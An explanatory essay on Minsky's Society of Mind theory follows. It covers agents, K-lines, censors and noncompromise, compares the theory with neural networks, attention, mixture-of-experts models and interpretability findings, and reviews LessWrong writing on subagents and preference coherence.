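# Minsky's Society of Mind as a model for AI agents, subagents and multi-agent systems

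## The theory Minsky published in 1986

The Society of Mind is a theory of human thought by Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Its central claim, set out in *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986), is that a mind consists of a great many small processes, which he called agents, and has no single intelligent core. In this theory, each agent is "mindless by itself", and intelligence comes from the way agents connect.

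Minsky used "agent" to mean a mental process simple enough to understand, with no intelligence of its own. He insisted on this because an explanation of thinking is circular if it relies on parts that can themselves think, since their thinking would also need explaining. In current AI, an agent is usually something much larger, a complete language model that works through a long task with tools. Some writers on decision-making use "subagent" for a part of a mind with goals of its own.

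### The block-building robot

The theory came out of an engineering problem (Singh, 2003, *Examining the Society of Mind*). Towards the end of the 1960s, Minsky, his MIT colleague Seymour Papert and their students built one of the first robots to combine a camera with a mechanical hand. The robot had to look at a structure of children's building blocks and build a copy. Getting it to do this took several years and hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp. Minsky recalled that every method they tried needed help from others. The camera image alone seldom gave the robot enough information to work out the shape of an object, so its programs also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

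Most AI researchers at the time had a different idea of how to build a problem solver. Allen Newell, who had helped to write one of the first general problem-solving programs, argued in 1962 that it should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". He compared it to an explorer crossing the countryside, carrying one context everywhere. In Minsky and Papert's experience, seeing, grasping and talking each broke down into far more subtasks than one process with one context could handle.

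Minsky kept much of Newell's work. One important kind of agency in the book, the difference-engine, comes directly from the program that Newell wrote with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. A difference-engine compares the present situation with a goal and turns on methods that reduce each difference. But Minsky rejected the idea that one such process could run a whole mind.

The US Office of Naval Research paid for much of the later work. Minsky's report to that office, *ONR Final Report 1988*, dates the hypothesis to the early 1970s, so it had been developing for well over a decade when the book came out.

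### Agents and agencies

Early in the book, Minsky works through a long example of a child stacking blocks. One of the child's agents, Builder, specialises in making towers, but it relies on other agents to choose a place, add a block and determine whether the tower is high enough. The Add agent relies in turn on Find, Get and Put, which rely on simpler agents for seeing, grasping, moving and releasing. The simplest agents, such as Grasp, can be used for tasks other than building towers.

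An agency is a group of agents that together do what none of them can do alone. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* applies the term when one considers what the whole group achieves, not what each part does. Seen from outside, together with everything under it, Builder is an agency that makes towers, but from inside it is one small agent that only switches a few others on.

Minsky pointed out almost at once that a tree of this kind leaves a lot unexplained. For example, Find should never pick a block that is holding up the tower, so the society needs some way to connect the search for blocks with its purpose, which the tree doesn't provide. Much of the book is about mechanisms that might supply this sort of coordination.

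### Storing and restoring a state of mind

Minsky drastically simplified his model by treating every agent as either fully on or fully off. A mental state is then a list of which agents are on at a given time, and a partial mental state lists which agents in some group are on. Remembering something means recreating part of an old list.

The K-line is the mechanism that does this. When a person solves a problem, a K-line forms and attaches itself to the agents that are active at the time. Muco (2015), in *The Society of Mind*, described it to an MIT class as rather like a wire. Later, a similar problem activates the K-line, which turns those agents back on. The effect spreads through the agents' own connections, and the person ends up in roughly the state of mind that worked before. According to Singh, the restored state can include traces of false starts and surprises as well as the solution,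 which may help when the new problem differs a little from the old one.

In section 8.1, *K-Lines*, Minsky uses an analogy from Kenneth Haase, a student at the MIT laboratory. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will be marked red, and next time you can take out all the red tools before you start. If you use a different colour for each kind of job, some tools will end up with several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines.

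A K-line that reactivated every agent from an earlier occasion at full strength could make a person lose track of the current problem. Minsky therefore proposed that a K-line connects strongly to agents at one level of detail and only weakly to agents at higher and lower levels. The weak connections supply default assumptions, which more specific information about the new case easily displaces. Remembering how one bicycle was repaired thus brings back the general method without making the person expect the same rusty bolt.

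### Blocking thoughts and supervising them

Much of what a person knows is what to avoid. Minsky assigned this knowledge to two kinds of agent, suppressors and censors. A suppressor blocks an action after the bad idea has occurred, so the person has to stop and think of an alternative. A censor acts earlier, by interrupting the states of mind that usually come before the bad idea. Suppose a child has learned that pulling out a bottom block brings the tower down. A suppressor stops the child's hand once the child has thought of pulling the block, while a censor keeps the child's attention from settling on the bottom row.

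Minsky took the idea of a censor from Freud and suspected that such agents might make up most of human memory. He explained that psychologists had neglected them because it is hard to study what people do not think. The same difficulty counts against his own guess, since a censor that works perfectly leaves almost nothing to observe. He returned to the subject in other work. MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography* lists a 1980 memo that treats humour as a way of learning about faulty reasoning, and a 1994 article on "negative expertise", the skill of not making mistakes.

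A person can go round in circles or get lost in detail with almost any method of solving problems. To deal with such failures, Minsky proposed the B-brain, a part of the mind that watches and adjusts another part, the A-brain. The A-brain receives signals from the outside world, while the B-brain is connected only to the A-brain. When the B-brain detects certain patterns in the A-brain's activity, such as a repeating sequence, it can interrupt that activity.

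A B-brain can detect a loop without knowing what the A-brain is working on, much as someone who can't read music can still hear that a record is stuck. If it had to understand the work to supervise it, it would be another intelligent mind inside the first, and Minsky's explanation would again be circular. A B-brain of this kind can catch repetition or confusion, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the A-brain reaches smoothly.

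### Conflict and the principle of noncompromise

In *3.1 Conflict*, Minsky adds Wrecker, an agent that knocks towers down. When Wrecker sees nothing to smash, it gets Builder to build a tower. Eventually the tower is tall enough for Wrecker, but Builder is still trying to make it taller, and no compromise between adding a block and demolishing the tower makes sense.

The principle of noncompromise deals with such deadlocks at the level above the conflicting agents. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces the book's statement that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. Suppose Builder and Wrecker both work under an agent for play, which competes with agents for eating and sleeping. While Builder and Wrecker obstruct each other, play weakens. If the deadlock goes on, eating takes over and the child leaves the blocks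 to look for food, without any agent having to work out whether Builder or Wrecker was right.

The book's glossary instead emphasizes that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and give control to another, independent agency. That agency may settle the disagreement, whereas a hungry child just leaves it unresolved.

In *10.8 Education and Development*, Minsky has a parent ask why his agents are always attacking each other and can't cooperate. He replies that switching between alternatives is fairly easy to arrange, while cooperation and compromise require more complex interactions, which he leaves for later in the book. So the principle is partly a design choice to use the simplest mechanism that works, and not a discovery about children.

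### A worked example: the tall, thin glass

The principle is most useful in Minsky's explanation of an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, described in *10.1 Piaget's Experiments*. A child sees two short, wide jars and agrees that they hold equal amounts of water. As the child watches, the experimenter pours the water from one of them into a tall, thin jar, then asks which jar has more. Younger children tend to choose the tall jar, while older children say the amounts are the same.

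In *10.2 Reasoning About Amounts*, Minsky argues that most younger children already have the abilities they need, so their mistake doesn't come from lacking the concept of quantity. If the experimenter pours the water behind a cardboard screen and explains what is happening, quite a few of them answer that of course the amounts will be the same. Minsky argues that being swayed too much by the height of the water can't fully explain the mistake either, because most adults who see only the final scene also judge that the tall jar holds more. Children and adults therefore have both the right idea and the misleading impression, but differ in which one prevails when both are present.

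In *10.3 Priorities*, Minsky gives the child three agents. Tall answers "more" for a greater height, Thin answers "less" for a narrower shape, and Confined answers "the same" when nobody has added or removed anything. Pouring the water activates all three, and their answers disagree.

On Minsky's account, the younger child resolves this with a fixed order of priority in which Tall comes first. That is a reasonable habit because taller things are usually bigger, as children learn from standing back to back and from being around adults. But a fixed order cannot adapt to the situation, and here it produces the wrong answer.

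The older child has two additional agents, which Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, calls administrators. One, Appearance, sits above Tall and Thin. It gives "more" when Tall is active, "less" when Thin is active, and nothing when something looks both taller and thinner. The other, History, relies on Confined. After the pouring, Tall and Thin are both active, so Appearance gives no answer and History provides Confined's answer, "the same". This is an example of noncompromise, since no agent weighs height against width and the conflict between Tall and Thin removes both from the decision.

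The table sets the two arrangements side by side. The last row is Minsky's case, and the first two follow from the same rules.

| What the child sees | Tall | Thin | Confined | Answer if Tall has priority | Answer with Appearance and History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A taller glass of equal width, filled separately | more | no output | no output | more | more |
| A thinner glass of equal height, filled separately | no output | less | no output | less | less |
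| Water poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one | more | less | the same | more | the same |

Both children have the same three basic agents and differ only in the last row. Minsky credits this explanation to Papert and names the general lesson after him. Papert's principle holds that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from "acquiring new administrative ways to use what one already knows", not simply from new skills.

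The agents have to be grouped correctly. Minsky remarks that putting Tall together with Confined would only make things worse. Under the rules, those two would conflict over the poured water, their administrator would drop out, and Thin would be left to answer "less". Minsky says only that a growing mind must somehow exploit relationships among the agents' skills to find the right grouping, and that Tall and Thin are more like each other than either is like Confined. This is the weakest part of the explanation, because the principle makes forming such groups the main task of mental growth.

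Minsky also tells a story about his five-year-old twins, Julie and Henry. When a visiting psychologist, Gilbert Voyat, tried the water jar experiment on Julie, she said that one jar looked as if it had more, but that he should ask her brother, who "has conservation already". Minsky took this as a sign that a child can have many of the ingredients of the right judgement without having organised them.

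The account fits the behaviour well, but Minsky designed the agents to fit it. He conceded that it is hard to know whether younger children have an agent like Confined. A simpler theory, in which children gradually learn to trust what happened to the water over how it looks, predicts the same answers in all three rows of the table. Testing one theory against the other would require a case where the administrators change the predicted answer, and the book doesn't offer one.

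### Specialists and "sub-persons"

Singh warns that Minsky's societies are not much like human ones. People are general-purpose, and two strangers can usually find some way to explain things to each other. Minsky's agents are specialists, too simple to understand the languages of most other agents. The fewer things an agent does, the less likely any of them is to correspond to something another agent does. Grasp, for example, has no internal state that could stand for "thinner", so a message about thinness would be useless to it. *Selfless Minds*, a book chapter on the theory, similarly describes each agent as confined to a small world of "toy" problems.

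Minsky and Papert disagreed with some of their own students about how agents communicate. In the 1970s Carl Hewitt developed Actors, a model of computation in which many processes run at once and solve problems by exchanging messages. Minsky and Papert thought most of the content of a mind was too complicated to send in messages. In their theory, an agent usually just turns on other agents. The K-line between them stores which ones to turn on, so the sender doesn't need to understand the receiver's language. Minsky supposed that agencies often need no messages at all, because two agencies can represent the same thing in different ways and be linked so that a change in one produces a matching change in the other.

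Yet the parts in an earlier version of the theory were much more like people. Minsky and Papert tried to write the book together in the mid-1970s but gave up because the ideas were not mature enough. Singh quotes their unpublished 1976 draft, in which they wrote that everyone knows what it is like to hold a conversation with oneself. They meant to argue that such discussions really happen and that the participants really "exist". They imagined many "sub-persons", some of which hold useful knowledge, some of which warn or encourage the others, and some of which forbid certain thoughts. In the same draft, they wrote that no agent has significant intelligence by itself.

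These statements are hard to reconcile. A participant in a conversation needs a language and something to say, and an agent in Minsky's later sense has neither. The draft uses "internal agents" as another name for the sub-persons, which makes it hard to read them as large agencies instead. The ambiguity remained in 1986. A few pages after Minsky demands parts without thoughts or feelings, he introduces Builder by asking the reader to imagine that a child's mind contains "a host of smaller minds". His wording therefore gives some support to the view that the parts have their own preferences, but the definitions he settled on count against it.

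### Criticism and Minsky's response

The book's form was the first obstacle for anyone who wanted to test or build the theory. Kirkus Reviews called it unusual in 1987. Each page presents one idea under its own heading, because Minsky found a mind too complex for a story with a beginning and an end. In the prologue he admits that his explanations rarely run in straight lines. He writes that this was perhaps his fault, but he was inclined to blame the nature of the mind, which gets much of its power from messy connections. That may excuse the style, but Minsky left mechanisms scattered through the text, and Singh wrote his article partly to collect them.

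A harsher complaint is that the book lacks evidence. The pseudonymous blogger dyb (2026), in *Minsky Society of Mind at 40*, sums it up as "No experiments, no equations, no data." This is a little unfair, since Minsky draws on Piaget's experiments and his own years of work with the robot. But he reports no new experiment designed to prove the theory wrong, and his water jar example illustrates how easily agents can be made to fit a known result.

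Minsky had answered an earlier form of the complaint in 1977. He wrote that some colleagues would want lower-level details, but that the overall organisation of a mind raises real questions of its own, and that a detailed theory misses the point if machines that use it can't be made to think. By that standard, the natural test of his theory was to build a society of mind and see whether it thought.

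Singh, who was working with Minsky at the time, conceded in 2003 that there had been few attempts to implement much of the theory, whereas Newell's rival architecture, Soar, had gone through a series of working versions. Some researchers did use parts of Minsky's theory. Pattie Maes built a planning system directly inspired by it, and Robert Hearn wrote a programming language with K-lines as a basic element. Jaime Carbonell's "derivational analogy", in which a program replays the whole search that led to an earlier solution, including dead ends, came directly from the K-line idea. Other systems only resembled the theory. The Cyc project, for instance, divided its database of common sense into regions that may contradict one another, much like agencies, but took that design from John McCarthy. Singh explains the neglect by saying that Minsky was ahead of his time and that AI had split into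 subfields with little in common. An equally good explanation is that Minsky left so much of the detail to others.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave the book unusually full coverage in 1991, with four reviews and a long response from Minsky. The reviewers were Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar. *Contemplating Minds* (Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik, 1994) later reprinted the exchange. The blogger dyb claims that the reviews treated the book as philosophy and not as science, but quotes none of them. Dyer, at least, discussed the theory's mechanisms. He proposed other ways to represent frames, Minsky's structures for organising knowledge about a thing or an event, in neural networks.

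Minsky used part of his response to defend his vocabulary. He explained that English has no standard way to distinguish what a piece of machinery does as a single process, seen from outside, from how its internal structure produces that behaviour. He had reused the words "agent" and "agency" to mark the difference.

The response also extended the theory where agents seemed most isolated, by proposing a way for agencies to exchange complex descriptions. The sending agency rebuilds an idea step by step out of its own frames, and each step produces a signal. The receiving agency uses these signals to build a corresponding version in its own, different terms. This works only if the two already agree well enough on what each signal means, though Minsky had said in 1977 that he wanted a theory of mind to do without such shared conventions.

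## Whether the theory fits neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a result, and the network learns by changing its weights. Nearly all current AI runs on such networks. Their units resemble agents in Minsky's sense, which this section uses throughout, because no unit is intelligent on its own. Minsky himself had built a learning network long before he developed the Society of Mind theory.

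### Minsky's learning machine

Minsky called his machine the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, or SNARC. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, dates it to 1951 and says it had forty neurons. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, explained that it learned by using small magnetic clutches to adjust electrical controls, which set the probability that each artificial synapse would pass a signal from one neuron to another. The machine could simulate a rat learning its way through a maze. Because of an accident in the design, several simulated rats could run at once, and when one found a good path, the others tended to follow it. Some part was usually broken, but this made little difference because the wiring was so random.

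SNARC also had limits that Minsky found hard to explain. It seemed unable to learn some problems, and a larger network sometimes did worse than a smaller one. This led him to work "from the top down", starting from how people solve problems. In a 1981 interview that Liu quotes, he also said he had decided that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he couldn't afford. Unlike the cost, SNARC's limits give a reason to expect that much bigger networks would fail too.

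### *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt found a reliable learning procedure for a simple kind of network, the perceptron. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out mathematically what such a device can and can't compute. A perceptron applies many small tests to a figure X. Each test φ gives 1 or 0, each has a weight α, and the perceptron answers "yes" if the weighted sum is above a threshold θ:

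α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

A seesaw with pebbles on it works the same way. Each pebble adds its distance from the pivot to a total, with distances on the left counted as negative, and the seesaw tips to the right if the total is above zero.

They proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its tests covers only a small region. The proof uses a figure much longer than any of these regions, with two possible shapes for each end. The figure starts out disconnected. Changing either end alone connects it, and changing both leaves it disconnected.

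Let s be the weighted sum minus the threshold for the starting figure. The figure is not connected, so s must be negative. Changing the left end affects only the tests near that end, and must raise the total by an amount a that makes s + a positive. Likewise, changing the right end must add an amount b that makes s + b positive. Both a and b are therefore positive. With both ends changed, the total is s + a + b, which is also positive, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "connected".

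Many people took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert disagreed in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert). He wrote that the book had demonstrated "something much less than this", serious limits on one-layer perceptrons. He said it had also misleadingly suggested that these perceptrons were the heart of the field. The proof above does not cover networks with more layers, in which later units combine the results of earlier ones.

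In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert made an argument that also applies to larger networks. If a network does two unrelated jobs at once in separate regions, each job gets only part of the network, and dividing the network further leaves almost nothing for each. If the same units do both jobs, the jobs interfere with each other except where they happen to be compatible. According to the book's description on AbeBooks, the open problem is how "agents" with individuality can emerge in a network, and solving it would connect neural networks with the society of mind.

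### Components of a mind, or the whole of it

Minsky gave his fullest answer in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), an essay that *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991. He thought networks were good at recognising patterns and poor at planning and reasoning, while programs that manipulate symbols had the opposite strengths. In his view, a mind would need both, in many specialised agencies, along with managers to switch between them. He imagined future designers choosing ready-made learning modules and deciding what each should learn and which agencies should reward which others. He compared this work to sculpture, and to politics because there would have to be "watchers to watch each watcher".

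Minsky gave several arguments against using a single large network. In his 1988 report to the Office of Naval Research, he predicted that if one highly connected network learned very different kinds of tasks, the tasks would interfere with each other more as the network grew. He compared this to a gene whose product serves both the heart and the brain. Any change that helps one organ is likely to harm the other, so neither can improve much until the gene is duplicated and the copies can evolve separately.

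He also thought that uniform networks lacked the short-term memory to set one problem aside, work on another and return to the first. He considered opacity the most serious difficulty. Once a unit has added several numbers together, nothing downstream can recover them from the sum. Other parts of the mind could therefore use a network's results but not its knowledge, and it would be hard to work out which connections had contributed to a success.

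Minsky knew of the opposing proposal to build "one single, huge net" and let it learn its whole organisation. He accepted that this was possible in principle, since evolution had produced brains through one long search, but that search had taken a billion years and an enormous number of lives.

The modern argument for a single network is that predicting text well requires understanding. Liu quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who describes a model first learning which letters are common, then words, then which words go together, and later how to keep pronouns consistent. Each step reduces the error only slightly but requires more understanding than the last. If the network is large enough, training will keep rewarding whatever internal organisation reduces the error further. Minsky's point about evolution is weaker here, because a model trained on human writing starts from what evolution produced.

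Large language models have largely settled the practical question against Minsky. One network can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and larger networks have generally become better at all of these together, so interference has not grown as he predicted. Minsky did allow that the size at which uniform networks fail might be "quite large enough for our purposes". He was closer to the truth about memory. Language models do much better on long problems when they can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which gives them the temporary storage he said they would need. Opacity has not stopped networks from learning, although it makes them hard to inspect.

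None of this refutes the society of mind, because a single network could learn to be a society. To be one, a trained network would need much more than specialised parts, because those parts would also have to be organised as Minsky described. In his theory, agencies have few connections with each other and use different internal languages. Managers work from summaries of what their subordinates do, and agents that conflict lose influence instead of averaging their answers.

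### K-lines and attention

The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses an operation called attention. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the current token it computes a list of numbers called a query, and for that token and each earlier one it computes a key and a value. It scores every key against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the values in those proportions. The result for a pronoun can therefore include information from the name it refers to.

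Like a K-line, attention brings back part of an earlier state when something in the present triggers it. Both also work by degrees, since a K-line attaches strongly to some agents and weakly to others. Minsky suggested using K-lines in neural networks to record features of a network's activation state.

But a K-line is a lasting memory that forms after a success, while attention draws on every token in the current text, useful or not, and keeps nothing once the text is gone. A K-line also restores an earlier state of mind, while attention adds a blend of information from those tokens to whatever the model is already computing. Researchers can do something closer to what Minsky had in mind by recording a model's activity on one text and adding it back while the model processes another, but the researchers decide what to store and when to restore it. The likeness between K-lines and attention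 is also a coincidence, because attention came out of research on machine translation.

### Agencies and experts

A mixture-of-experts model looks more like a society, at least by its name. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large block of units in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses among them. The router gives each expert a score for the current token and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores:

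output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, and each g is the weight the router gives to one of them. The next layer has its own router, which chooses again from that layer's own experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 257 experts in each of 58 layers, or about 15,000 in all. In each of these layers, the router selects eight experts for each token, and one more always runs.

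The router has something in common with Builder, which switches on other agents without using any information about how they do their work. Minsky's heart-and-brain gene also has a parallel. He conjectured that when a network gets stuck, it should help to copy its important units and let the copies develop differently. Some developers now create experts by copying one trained block several times and continuing the training.

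The experts' specialities are less like an agency's work. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) examined a model with eight experts per layer and found no obvious division by subject. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. The clearer patterns concerned the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) found considerably more specialisation in a model with 64 smaller experts per layer. Some handled far more than their share of scientific papers or computer code, and others concentrated on particular kinds of words.

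So experts can specialise, and how much they do depends on the model's design and training. But an expert performs only one step of computation on one token, which is far too little for it to be an agency for building towers or understanding stories. A group of experts in different layers that regularly work together would be a better candidate. Even then, each layer blends the outputs of its chosen experts, whereas under Minsky's principle of noncompromise they would drop out if they disagreed. Developers also usually train the router to spread work fairly evenly so that no expert sits idle, a goal unrelated to how a mind divides its tasks.

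### Agents, features and circuits

The best evidence comes from looking inside trained models. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so units are poor candidates for Minsky's agents. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity as a combination of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". A circuit is a set of features that influence one another as the model produces an answer.

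*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) applies this method to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, its features form two main paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Like Minsky's Grasp agent, the last-digit feature is reusable. It also becomes active in some texts that don't ask for addition, such as tables where the next number depends on a sum.

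When the model is asked how it got the answer, its output describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This fits Minsky's expectation, in the 1990 essay, that most agents would do their jobs "knowing virtually nothing of how it is done". He also thought that people only occasionally learn something genuine by examining their own minds.

Another circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku works by inhibition. In conversation, a "can't answer" feature is on by default and leads to replies such as "I don't know". If a question mentions a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names switch the "can't answer" feature off and the model answers. An invented name leaves the feature on. Mistakes can occur when a name is familiar to the model but it has little information about the person, because the name alone may be enough to switch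 the feature off.

The "can't answer" feature acts as one of Minsky's suppressors. The features for known names act a little like a manager, since they help determine whether the model gives an answer but don't contain the answer. This is only a resemblance, and inhibition was part of neural network models long before Minsky wrote about the society of mind.

These findings strongly support the claim that trained networks contain specialised parts. The researchers tested many of their circuits by changing features inside the model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing the Texas features with California ones changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. It is less clear how much of the model works this way. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.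 It also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

The evidence on organisation mostly counts against Minsky. In a transformer, every layer reads from the same list of numbers for each token and adds its results to that list. Parts in different layers therefore share a medium, whereas Minsky expected agencies to be unable to read each other's representations. Addition is also a form of compromise. If two features push towards different answers, the answer depends on the totals, much as in a perceptron, whereas the older child in the water jar example ignores both Tall and Thin because they disagree. A network could learn a circuit that behaves like that child, but the arithmetic and Michael Jordan examples don't require one.

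Minsky did foresee what might make a network's parts easier to find. In the 1990 essay he called for a mechanism to oppose "the accumulation of many weak connections" and favour simple, localised structures. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced nearly all the weights in small language models to be zero. They could then isolate compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the matching quotation mark. One unit detects that there is a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and attention carries the result to the end of the text. These parts are about as simple as Minsky's agents, but the researchers had to impose the sparse connections. Such models also need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability.

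## Subagents and coherence on LessWrong, 2018 to 2025

On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, many writers treat a mind as a collection of subagents. A subagent is a part of a larger agent, modelled as having its own goals or beliefs. "Agent" here means anything that makes choices according to its preferences, such as a person, a company or a machine. Minsky's agents are much simpler and have no preferences.

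### Where Sotala's subagents came from

The writer Kaj Sotala began one of the most detailed accounts of subagents in January 2019. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, argued that thinking of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals is often useful but sometimes fails to predict what the person does. His main sources for an alternative were Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a client's mind as a group of parts, and global workspace theory, in which separate brain systems share information by bringing it into consciousness. The collected posts, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, describe the brain as a set of subsystems that communicate partly through consciousness.

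Sotala's model resembles Minsky's but isn't based on it. When a reader asked whether he knew *The Society of Mind*, Sotala replied that he had looked only at its beginning. The subagents there seemed very low-level to him and the approach felt like 1980s AI, so it hadn't seemed the most useful thing to read.

Sotala quoted *The Society of Mind* at length in one post, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019). In the passage, Minsky is getting sleepy over a problem and imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it. His anger keeps him working. Minsky explains that his agency for Work exploited Anger to hold off Sleep. Work can't switch Sleep off directly, because a species able to do so would wear itself out and die. The passage comes closer to Sotala's view than most of the book, since Minsky compares these tricks to the ways people exploit each other. But Sotala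 used it as an interlude while presenting a model he was already building from other sources.

### Akrasia as disagreement

Akrasia means acting against one's own better judgement, as when someone keeps scrolling through social media while wishing to stop. Any theory of subagents has to explain both akrasia and why people usually act sensibly. Sotala counts behaviour as coherent if a person who becomes aware of a better strategy switches to it.

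In his model, a default planning subagent looks for the best thing to do. Protectors can overrule it to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly wrong. His example is Eric, who learns as a child that disagreeing with people is unsafe and develops a protector that makes him say yes to everything. This leaves him no time for himself as an adult, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third produces exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse. His behavior can look irrational to him while keeping him out of situations that part of his mind treats as catastrophic.

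Sotala explained habits differently, using one neuroscience model of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in selecting actions. In this model, many brain systems send in "bids" for or against an action, and a strong bid inhibits the competing systems until one action wins. When someone wants to stop checking their phone when bored, an old habit bids for the phone and a planning system bids for something else. The old habit's bids carry more weight because it has been rewarded many times. With practice, the new behaviour can gain enough weight to win without the planning system's help.

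Sotala concludes that people fail to change because only some of their subsystems are convinced that the change is good. If so, change should be hardest when the benefits are distant or uncertain, or when the person is under stress and the brain falls back on what worked before. Experiments on habits fit the prediction about stress. For example, rats under chronic stress become less responsive to changes in the value of a reward.

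But the same experiments fit a simpler theory, in which a fast habit system competes with a slow planning system and neither has beliefs or goals. Sotala says he is drastically simplifying when he calls the neural pattern behind a habit a subagent. Such subagents are about as simple as Minsky's agents, while his planner is much closer to a whole mind. The model also explains opposite outcomes too easily, since it can attribute a failed resolution to a subagent that disagreed and a successful one to that subagent having too little weight. A proper test would have to measure the weights without inferring them from the behaviour.

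### A committee that can't agree on pizza

John Wentworth came to subagents through decision theory. People who study AI risk often cite coherence theorems, which are meant to show that an agent either acts as if it were maximising a utility function or wastes resources, judged by its own preferences. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) pointed out that arguments of this kind have trouble with incomplete preferences, where for some pairs of options the agent neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

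Suppose someone prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best, but won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. They are not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent person would accept either trade if it were free. No single utility function describes these choices, because if either topping had a higher utility, the person would trade the other for it.

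A committee of two can reproduce them. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, and the committee accepts a trade only if it makes neither worse off. Writing the pepperoni member's utility first, the four pizzas are:

plain (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both (1, 1)

The committee agrees to trade plain pizza for pepperoni because one member likes pepperoni more and neither likes it less. The pepperoni member vetoes trading pepperoni for mushroom because they like mushroom less. Nobody can exploit this committee, because it accepts a trade only if each member likes the new pizza at least as much as the old one. No series of such trades can end with a pizza that either member likes less than the one they started with.

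Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that never go round in a circle, provided there are finitely many options. More complicated preferences may need more members. He thought this mattered because real systems often have preferences that depend on their history. His main example is a market, where what it will accept depends on which of its traders are rich.

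*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) gives numbers for such a market. Alice puts twice as much weight on peppers as on mushrooms, Bob does the opposite, and the price is three peppers per mushroom. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, starting with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade raises her utility and the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, starting with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade lowers his utility and the market refuses. The price is the same in both cases, so an outsider who looks only at prices can't predict whether the market will accept.

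Wentworth suggested that human behaviour, too, approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers in most situations. His argument supports this less than it seems to, because a single person who has never decided between two toppings could make the same choices as the committee. Unanimity is also a strange rule for a brain. In the comments, one reader thought a majority or plurality of subagents would be more realistic. Another replied that only subagents strong enough to block a decision matter, and that decisions seem to require all of those to agree. Sotala's protectors would be subagents of this kind.

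### Why the members might merge

*Why Not Subagents?*, a June 2023 post by Wentworth and David Lorell, largely reversed the argument. A committee whose members each have a veto can't be tricked into losses, but it can pass up gains. If its members can make agreements in advance, they have a reason to stop vetoing, and the committee starts to behave like a single utility maximiser.

Nate Soares had argued this point to Wentworth in the conversation behind the dialogue. In one of his examples, a market receives two offers. The first takes one pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, so Alice vetoes it. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob vetoes it. If they accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two extra peppers. She could give him one, and each would be a pepper better off.

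The members can gain even if only one trade ever arrives and they can't compensate each other afterwards. Suppose there are two possible trades, equally likely. The first changes Alice's utility by +3 and Bob's by −1, and the second changes Alice's by −1 and Bob's by +3. Before they know which one is coming, they can agree on a policy:

| Policy | Alice's expected change | Bob's expected change |
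|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept both | +1 | +1 |

If both subagents must approve a trade, they refuse whichever one arrives and stay at zero. Both do better if they agree beforehand to accept either trade. Each trade raises the sum of their utilities by 2, so a pair that keeps this agreement acts just like one agent that maximises the sum.

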